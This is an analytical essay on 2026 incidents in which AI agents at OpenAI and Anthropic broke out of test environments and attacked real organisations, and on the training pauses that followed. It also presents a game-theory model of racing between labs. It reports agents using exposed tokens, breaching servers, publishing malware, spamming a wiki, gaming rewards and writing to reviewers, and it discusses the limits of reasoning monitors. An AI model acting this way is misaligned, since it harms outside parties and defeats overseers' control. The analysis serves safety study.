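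In the second case, the AI Security Institute had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another laboratory's models for 17. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left exposed. The evaluation began on 25 July. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

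Anthropic's incidents look similar. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use only. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic may have been one of the other laboratories affected by Irregular's mistake, but OpenAI did not name those laboratories in its account.

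Google's and Meta's models also attacked outside systems from test environments without the companies' knowledge, according to DT Next. That makes it hard to blame only one company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that the incidents were "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that other companies were not much better.

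The incidents with the most detailed accounts compare as follows:

| Incident | Stage | Main cause | Damage | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, post on GitHub | Internal evaluation | Conflicting instructions and a flaw in the test environment | A research result became public | Short: OpenAI "quickly" withdrew the post |
| OpenAI, message board in May | Training | Tasks that agents could not complete as intended, and a shared service | Unauthorised internet access | A team noticed in late May, but no effective response followed |
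| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Internal evaluation, after training had reinforced similar behaviour | Impossible tasks, missing safeguards and unheeded warnings | 41 servers, credentials, private code and data | 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Outside evaluation | Test environment connected to the internet by mistake | One real website breached | Unknown |
| OpenAI and another laboratory, AI Security Institute's test | Outside evaluation | Internet access without clear limits | Unauthorised use of outside services | Up to 3 days |
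| Anthropic | Evaluation | Misconfigured tests | Three organisations breached | Unknown; disclosed up to four months later |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | A gap in network restrictions | None reported | Stopped about 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

Five of the seven incidents arose in evaluation and two in training. Some of the other trouble with OpenAI's long-running model came from internal use. Evaluations probably account for most of the incidents because laboratories testing for hacking ability tell a model to attack something and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They run these tests as a precaution, but in July such testing led to the attack on Hugging Face. A laboratory that had never tested its models for hacking would not have attacked Hugging Face in this way, but it would also have known less about what its models could do. Agents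 at OpenAI were already breaking rules in ordinary training tasks.

Several of the models had been released in some form. Customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, with its safeguards on. But the incidents involved versions or settings that the public did not have, which can be more dangerous than the released product.

### Whether a careful laboratory would have been safe

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before public deployment. The incidents support this, but they do not show that the danger arises regardless of what a laboratory does. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, safeguards that had been missing during the incident. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring a model's written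 reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Both estimates benefit from hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitoring partly by studying this incident, so the monitoring would probably do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attacking agents if the number fell in proportion, though it might fall further because many agents joined only after seeing others at work on the message board. But a company that wants to measure the most a model can do cannot give it instructions that hold it back, so it must rely entirely on monitoring and on the test environment to contain the model.

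Monitoring of this kind also depends on models writing down what they are doing, which they did very openly in July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its next major model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Precautions that would have been enough in July may therefore be too weak for later models, even if a laboratory applies all of them.

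An OpenAI employee told TIME, according to The Decoder, that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". The September incident is the best evidence for that view. An agent found a gap even though OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls, had monitoring in place and used a reward that discouraged the behaviour. But the automatic stop was broken and staff did not know what to do, so the incident does not show what would happen at a laboratory whose precautions all worked.

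On this evidence, careful practice makes an escape less likely and ends it sooner. Ending it sooner matters a great deal, even when a laboratory can't prevent the first escape. A first escape is mostly a step risk, because nobody knows in advance how a more persistent model will behave in a test environment. The harm that follows is a state risk, because the agents do more damage the longer they run. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, with an interruption in early July. Anthropic's models were breaching organisations in tests about three months before the company disclosed this.

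### How much of it was haste

OpenAI executives put the release date first in their reply to the employees who had warned them about monitoring. This is the most direct evidence that haste contributed. In the same DT Next article, Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of a security company, said that OpenAI had focused more on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure. He was judging from outside the company, but the executives' reply is consistent with his view.

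Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters, according to The Decoder, that the company often runs several evaluations at once. These produce so much data so fast that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, and the models run on a separate system that OpenAI does not monitor by default. This explains how hundreds of agents could cooperate for days without anyone understanding what they were doing. It does not establish that a deadline was to blame, because a company could run many tests at once to be thorough and still neglect to hire or build enough supervision.

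OpenAI also appears to have rushed back to testing in July. It discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed its hacking evaluations two days later. If it had waited two weeks, the length of its later pause in some reinforcement learning, it would have resumed on 19 July, and the attack would not have happened when it did. An attack could still have happened later unless staff had used the wait to find out what the message board was for.

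Other facts fit misunderstanding better than haste. The responders who let the evaluation continue on 27 June had little to gain by doing so, because stopping it would not have delayed the training of any model and OpenAI had no plans to release Internal Model 1. OpenAI says that the people in charge of security on 5 July did not know what the team in May had seen. A company can fail to pass on a warning whether or not it is in a hurry, although rapid growth and a heavy workload make such failures more likely.

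Irregular's mistake was to connect a test environment to the internet and pick a name that belonged to a real website. Checking both would have taken hardly any time, and no one has produced evidence that Irregular was rushing. Several laboratories used the same environment, so a single mistake could cause incidents at careful and careless laboratories alike. The number of incidents at a laboratory is therefore a poor measure of how careful it is.

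Companies that shortened tests or omitted reports gained time almost entirely in the release race. Some of the precautions missing in the 2026 incidents would have delayed training instead. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it says that the scale of its runs makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. It would have had the model later if it had inspected more tasks beforehand or built better-isolated environments. Monitoring the evaluations, by contrast, would have required mainly money and computing power. The incidents are therefore a second known case, after the security work that OpenAI paused to do in August, in which a company may have gained training time by doing too little, though we cannot tell from them how much.

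### Incidents that outsiders did not hear about from the company

DT Next reports about a dozen known incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations, hid mistakes or broke other rules, more than for any other company. But OpenAI has published a long technical report and let METR read more than a thousand transcripts, and a company that looks for misbehaviour and reports it will appear worse than one that does neither. METR writes that it was aware of this while drafting, because a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

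SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's editing history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models.

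The wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face left traces on other people's computers. When agents break rules only inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's did for much of May and June, outsiders have no traces to find. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. A laboratory that has reported no incidents may be careful or lucky, or it may have failed to notice incidents or chosen not to disclose them.

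One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. The attack came to light partly by chance, because the agents attacked a company that kept good records and announced the breach within three days of its end, and because they left a trail back to OpenAI.

Outsiders may soon learn more about what happens inside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

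## What pauses in training and holds on release cost in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their work in 2026, partly because of the incidents with their unreleased models. These delays are the best evidence so far of how much time a real laboratory loses by being careful. Most of the delays whose length is known lasted between three days and six weeks, and both companies stayed in contention. But several delays slowed the training of models that had not been released by early December, so some of their effect is still to come.

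### OpenAI's two training pauses

On 20 July OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running its most capable models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

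OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra, so the hold slowed the training of those versions but did not delay the first, which OpenAI was about to release. The two-week pause interrupted some of the first Astra's training, so it probably slowed that model in both the training race and the deployment race.

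The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some of them reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving this research into an "offline world".

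OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

Monitoring may delay training more than a pause does in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. Reinforcement learning spends much of its computing power on the model's attempts at tasks, and OpenAI now monitors those attempts whenever its most capable models use tools. If a ten-week run consisted entirely of monitored attempts and OpenAI had no computing power to spare, the run would take twelve weeks. The delay in a real run would be shorter, but it would recur with every model, whereas a pause happens once.

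### Anthropic's delays before and after its incidents

Anthropic's first known delay of the year came in February, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding many caveats to its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

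By the spring Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the tasks and graders it used in reinforcement learning, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Freezing changes did not necessarily stop training, so the company probably lost less than a month of training time.

Also starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards. Its product teams stopped work on most new features, and most teams did not return to their usual work until early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these transfers alongside the measures that followed the July incidents, but most of this work came before the incidents.

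After the incidents, Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks while it hardened its test environments and added monitoring that could block an action in real time. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, called this a pause in the training of unreleased models, which makes it sound broader than it was. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, though some high-risk tasks were still on hold. If the pause began on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed its first incidents, it lasted about a month at most for the tasks that had resumed.

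The longest delay was to pre-training. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its 26 October application to sell shares to the public, disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training a new base model, the model that later training refines, to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts the delay at more than a month. This may be the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei described in his November essay, since a company can decide in October to postpone a November run, but they could also be two separate delays.

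A six-week pause may set a developer back by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. He also warned that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

### Holding back a release while training continues

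OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a laboratory slowing down only in the release race. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI intended to keep training the base model. The September pause was still under way that day and ended three days later, but the release remained shelved.

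OpenAI may have lost first place because of the decision. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. That is one commentator's opinion, and GPT-6.1 might not have beaten Opus 5.5 anyway.

OpenAI had already slowed the release of the first Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had told the White House it would delay the release. OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, though Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days later and 19 days before Opus 5.5 came out. A release on 7 August would have put Astra on the market 46 days before Opus 5.5, but the model was still in development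 then, so the delay shortened that lead by at most 27 days and probably by less.

By the end of November Anthropic had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to an article reposted as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. But that model came out on 18 November, 12 days before Amodei's essay, so its ranking may be due more to Google's progress than to Anthropic's hold.

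| Delay in 2026 | Length | Trigger | Race slowed | Visible loss of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training of Mythos Preview, February | 3 days | Model gaming its rewards | Training, and so release | None |
| Anthropic, changes to training tasks, April | About a month | Faulty tasks | Training, in part | Unclear |
| Anthropic, new product features, from April | Until early summer | Growing security risks | Release | Unclear |
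| OpenAI, some reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | Both | None |
| OpenAI, largest training run, to 28 August | Up to 39 days | Attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking ability | Training of later versions | Not yet visible |
| Anthropic, riskier training tasks, August | Several weeks | Incidents in outside tests | Training, in part | None |
| OpenAI, first Astra, from 7 August | Up to 27 days | Assessment of hacking ability | Mainly release | Up to 27 days ahead of Opus 5.5 |
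| OpenAI, frontier training, from 20 September | 11 days | Agent reaching the internet | Training | Not yet visible |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, from late September | Open-ended | Internal safety tests | Release | Possibly first place |
| Anthropic, pre-training, autumn | At least 6 weeks | Risk of theft, and alignment | Both | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic, general releases, by 30 November | Open-ended | Weak detection of misuse | Release | Unclear |

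### Compared with a lead of about seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many test results into one capabilities index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median lead on that index lasted about seven weeks. If rivals had kept to their own release dates, about half of the leading models would never have led had they been released seven weeks later.

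A delay matters more the longer it is relative to the gap between laboratories, as in the earlier calculation with one careful and one careless laboratory. A three-day delay is 6 percent of the median lead of seven weeks, OpenAI's 11-day pause is 22 percent, the two-week pause is 29 percent, and the six-week delay in pre-training is 86 percent. If the September pause also interrupted OpenAI's largest run, that run lost up to 50 days, slightly more than the median lead.

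Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for the same reason. According to Freedom Bunker, he said the leading American laboratories are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is therefore a large part of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. The lead over China may be shorter than he thinks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch estimate that the best open models, which include Chinese ones such as Moonshot's Kimi, are only about four months behind closed ones, and six weeks is about a third of that gap.

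However, Epoch's index dates models by their release, so it measures the release race. It would count GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI probably had the pre-trained model in August 2022. Nobody publishes a similar record of when each laboratory finishes training, so leads in the training race could be longer or shorter than seven weeks. The comparison is therefore much more reliable for a delayed release than for a delayed training run.

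A training pause can also take months to hurt the developer. OpenAI's success with the first Astra in September is weak evidence of how much it lost by holding back its largest run, because that run was for later versions. GPT-6.1 might have given an early indication, but OpenAI shelved it for a different reason. Anthropic will not begin pre-training its postponed base model until January, so customers could not notice the model's absence before 2027.

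One possible delayed cost is the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, and mentions several unpopular Claude models, a problem with data retention and the strength of Astra. The slowdown came soon after Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks and taken engineers off new features. Those decisions may have contributed, but the only evidence is the timing, and growth of 145 percent a quarter was unlikely to last anyway.

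### What Anthropic says a pause would cost

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reason, which is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

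This is the selection argument, applied mainly to the training race. Anthropic adopted it as a reason to promise less, and had a commercial interest in accepting it. If leads usually last about seven weeks, a laboratory will seldom have one long enough to count as significant, so a promise that depends on such a lead will seldom apply.

According to Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause*, Anthropic repeated in June that a pause by one company would only let its rivals pull ahead, but thought the world would benefit from being able to slow down together. That summer some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic wrote in its August post that a company can pace itself by putting safety before speed in its own decisions, but that preventing an industry-wide race to the bottom requires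 governments and competitors to coordinate in a way others can verify.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, makes the same distinction in practice. It proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Finance.ua's *Глава Anthropic закликає ШІ-компанії «уповільнити» розробку нових моделей заради безпеки* reports that Amodei wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and spend enough time on aligning and securing them, with independent evaluators confirming that they do. He did not ask companies to stop training. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the essay calls building AI too fast "reckless" but also warns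 that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers.

Six weeks later Anthropic told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less constrained rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. These warnings are weak evidence of how large these effects would be, because a company selling shares lists everything that might go wrong, partly to protect itself from lawsuits. Anthropic's list of risks ran to about 94 pages. thezvi, by contrast, thinks Anthropic played down in the filing how much it would be willing to give up for safety.

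According to Yeni Şafak, the filing shows that more than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, which helps put an upper limit on the cost. If the share was 80 percent in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion, recent models earned about $1 billion a week. Six weeks without a new model could then cost roughly $6 billion if customers refused to buy anything older. Most of them would surely keep using the previous model for a while, so the real loss would be much smaller unless a rival offered something better.

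In the autumn Anthropic was more cautious than its February policy required. It postponed pre-training even though Amodei considered the delay substantial. But protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's position, because a competitor that stole them would catch up at once. A laboratory can take this precaution purely to stay ahead, whereas it would need another reason to undertake, for example, a long study of how its model reasons.

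### Whether a pause after an accident counts as care

A sceptic could object that these pauses are no evidence of voluntary care. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic paused its riskier tasks after its models had broken into real organisations. With customers, journalists and politicians watching, both would have found it hard to carry on as before. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances compel it to act.

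The objection fits some cases better than others. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February and froze its training tasks in April, months before any of its incidents became public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of its own tests. Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay in pre-training, although by then every laboratory knew what had happened over the summer. The slowing of Astra in August is harder to classify, because an assessment of the model's abilities prompted it while OpenAI was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face.

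The evidence from the earlier cases is limited too, because it relies on Anthropic's own account. The company described the February and April measures in a post about its incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful beforehand. It planned to have METR review the incidents independently, but outsiders have not confirmed how long the earlier delays lasted or how much training they displaced.

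A two-week pause in reinforcement learning delays a model by the same amount whether a company chose the pause or felt forced into it. The motive does matter to the selection argument, because a forced pause delays the laboratory that had the accident. OpenAI may have saved about two weeks of training by not securing its research environments earlier. It then lost two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, and its largest run was delayed even longer. On those figures, OpenAI lost more time by neglecting security than it saved.

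That result depended on somebody noticing what the agents had done. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack, and OpenAI's staff would have overlooked the agent in September without an alert. If nobody notices a laboratory's agents breaking the rules, it does not have to pause and keeps whatever time it gained by being careless.

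## When rivals and regulators cannot see an unreleased model

A laboratory that slows down to be careful can't easily tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. It sees only the models they release, which may be months behind the ones they have. OpenAI had a pre-trained GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A company that broke an agreement to slow down could use such a delay to build a lead before anyone outside noticed. How much the delay matters depends on how long it lasts and whether the unreleased model is itself dangerous.

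### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, appeared 12 days after Amodei's September essay on pacing. It asks when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Its model works as follows:

- Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability $A$ grows at that speed.
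- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate $\lambda$, which may grow with the distance.
- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- Until then, firm $i$ earns $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$ per period, where $j$ is its rival and $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. It discounts future profits at a rate $r$.

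The danger is a state risk, so a leading model above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, even while both firms pause.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.3$, $g=0.5$, $r=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$ at any distance above the threshold. One unit of progress then raises a firm's own profits by 49 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent, and the chance of disaster above the threshold is just under 10 percent per period.

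If both firms start at the threshold with profits of 1 per period, they can pace, which means moving at speed $g$ and never exceeding the threshold, or they can both race. The value of each to a firm is

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}=\frac{1}{0.15}\approx 6.67,\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}=\frac{1}{0.2}=5.$$

Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If only one slows down, it loses its position and the danger continues.

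When each firm can see the other's progress, the outcome depends on the hazard. Lasting pacing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ (0.05 here), because disaster is too unlikely to restrain anyone. Constant racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is above $(1-g)\alpha$ (0.2 here), because a leader would gain by slowing down even briefly. Between these limits, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If $g$ rose to 0.8, they would fall to 0.02 and 0.08, and a hazard of 0.1 would rule out constant racing.

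Firms also have to start pacing early enough. Suppose they are level with each other but already above the threshold. They could both pause until safety catches up, but in the meantime their profits don't grow and the danger continues. In the example, two profit-seeking firms do better by pausing than by racing only if they are less than about 1.2 units above the threshold, a gap that safety research would close in 2.3 periods.

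### How long a firm can hide its progress

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm releases each model $L$ periods after building it. Until then, its rival cannot see the model, and the model neither earns money nor endangers anyone. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has departed from pacing, then races forever.

A firm that secretly races from the start gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but at top speed it can only stop the lead from growing. Secret racing is worth

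$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds,$$

where $\Lambda_s$ is the hazard that has built up $s$ periods after the first faster model comes out. The first integral covers the profits from models built while the rival was still pacing, and the second covers those from later models. The calculation leaves out profits from the first $L$ periods, which come from older models and are the same either way.

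The paper's Proposition 4 compares $B(L)$ with $P$. It uses the effective hazard $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard, and the highest hazard that can occur, $\bar\lambda$:

- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}}<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag.
- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}}\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $\bar\lambda<(1-g)\alpha$, they can sustain it only when $L\le L^*$, where $B(L^*)=P$.
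- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}}\ge(1-g)\alpha$, they can sustain it at every lag.

With a constant hazard, both $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ and $\bar\lambda$ equal $\lambda$. The example therefore falls under the middle condition, and the value of secret racing simplifies to

$$B(L)=20-15e^{-0.05L}.$$

Abandoning pacing is worth 5.73 with a lag of one period, 6.43 with two and 7.09 with three. Pacing is worth 6.67, so it holds only if the lag is shorter than about 2.4 periods. At that threshold, the lead is about 1.2 units, and while the firm survives, it earns 42 percent more than it would in a race between equals.

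The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard per period | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None, even if progress is visible |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1.4 periods |
| 0.10 | 2.4 periods |
| 0.15 | 5.9 periods |
| 0.20 or more | Any lag |

A period can be any length, as long as all the rates use the same one. If it is a year, the limit of 2.4 periods is much longer than any laboratory is known to have kept a leading model to itself. If it is three months, the limit is about seven months, roughly as long as OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it. But a hazard of 0.1 every three months is very high, equivalent to a one in three chance of disaster each year.

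A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down if its rival is sure to race.

Longer safety testing before release could encourage secret racing. If the lag is two periods and a new rule adds a third for testing, secret racing becomes worth more than pacing. But the lag matters only because it determines when the rival finds out. If an inspector told the rival after one period, secret racing would be worth 5.73 however long the model stayed unreleased. A laboratory could therefore test for as long as it liked without undermining an agreement, provided others knew what it was testing.

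### If the hidden model is dangerous

In the summer of 2026, unreleased models attacked outside companies, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that only released models create risk. Several of the race model's conclusions change without that assumption.

Pacing itself becomes unsafe if hidden models are as dangerous as released ones. In the paper, pacing firms keep their released models at the threshold, so their hidden models are $gL$ above it, which is one unit when the lag is two periods. Two firms that both keep to the agreement would then face a hazard of 0.1 in every period and a 63 percent chance of disaster within ten periods. To be safe, they would have to keep their hidden models at the threshold, and the public would get models one unit below it.

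Suppose that they do this, and that one firm then starts racing in secret. This calculation is not in the paper. The firm runs the risk of disaster at once, but earns nothing extra until it releases its first faster model $L$ periods later. If current profits are 1 per period, the expected profits up to that release are worth $4(1-e^{-0.25L})$, and with the later profits the total is

$$4+16e^{-0.25L}-15e^{-0.3L}.$$

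When hidden models are dangerous, racing in secret indefinitely is never worth more than about 5.5, whatever the lag, while pacing is worth 6.67. A firm that understood the danger would therefore do better by pacing, even if it could hide its progress for years. When hidden models are harmless, a long lag makes secret racing very attractive.

However, if a firm races anyway, others learn of it too late to prevent some of the danger. In the paper's version, the danger begins at release, which also alerts the rival. If a model is dangerous while still hidden, the chance of a disaster before the rival learns of the model is 21 percent with a lag of 2.4 periods and 45 percent with a lag of six.

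The deterrent also works only on a firm that knows its hidden model is dangerous. In June, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert about its agents because they did not realise what the agents were doing. A company that wrongly believes its unreleased models are harmless has the same incentives as in the original race model, even though it faces the dangers described in the revised one. It may find secret racing worthwhile, and nobody outside the company can react until the harm is under way.

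### Why information helps here and can hurt in the 2013 model

In the 2013 racing model, learning more about capabilities can make teams less careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival's progress sooner helps firms restrain themselves. The results differ mainly because firms can do different things with the information in each model.

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, so information can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them respond to a rival that does. In the newer model, firms can change speed at any moment. If one firm breaks an agreement to go slowly, the other sees it and races. Information makes this threat credible, so firms have less reason to break the agreement. Information doesn't help if disaster is very unlikely, because firms would then rather race even when they can see everything.

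Real laboratories could experience both effects. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that if a company publicly reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. In the economic model, the threat of that reaction deters firms from racing, but firms in the model never misread each other. A real company might shift computing power to internal use to run more safety tests, and a rival that mistook this for racing would start an unnecessary race. Under the model's strategy, in which a firm races forever after any departure from pacing, a single false alarm would end pacing permanently.

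This is an argument for telling rivals whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing everything about its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the public gets summaries and only regulators and trusted outsiders get the details.

### What the laws require before a release

Laws could shorten the lag by making companies report on models they have not released. California and New York both require some reporting on internal use, but California's reports go to the state in confidence, so rivals do not see them.

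California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Starting a training run does not trigger any of these requirements. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so outsiders may first read it on the day the model comes out.

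The law requires a large developer to send California's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill removed the assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. The state may therefore learn of a dangerous hidden model within about three months, but a rival deciding whether to keep pacing would not see the summaries.

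Confidential reports can still make a hidden model safer if officials act on them. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter a large laboratory from reporting too little.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also covers internal use. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues group it with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. They say all three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. They propose one report format for all three, and suggest that a company write a new report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model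 internally. The report's timing would then depend on when the model is first used, rather than on its release or a fixed date.

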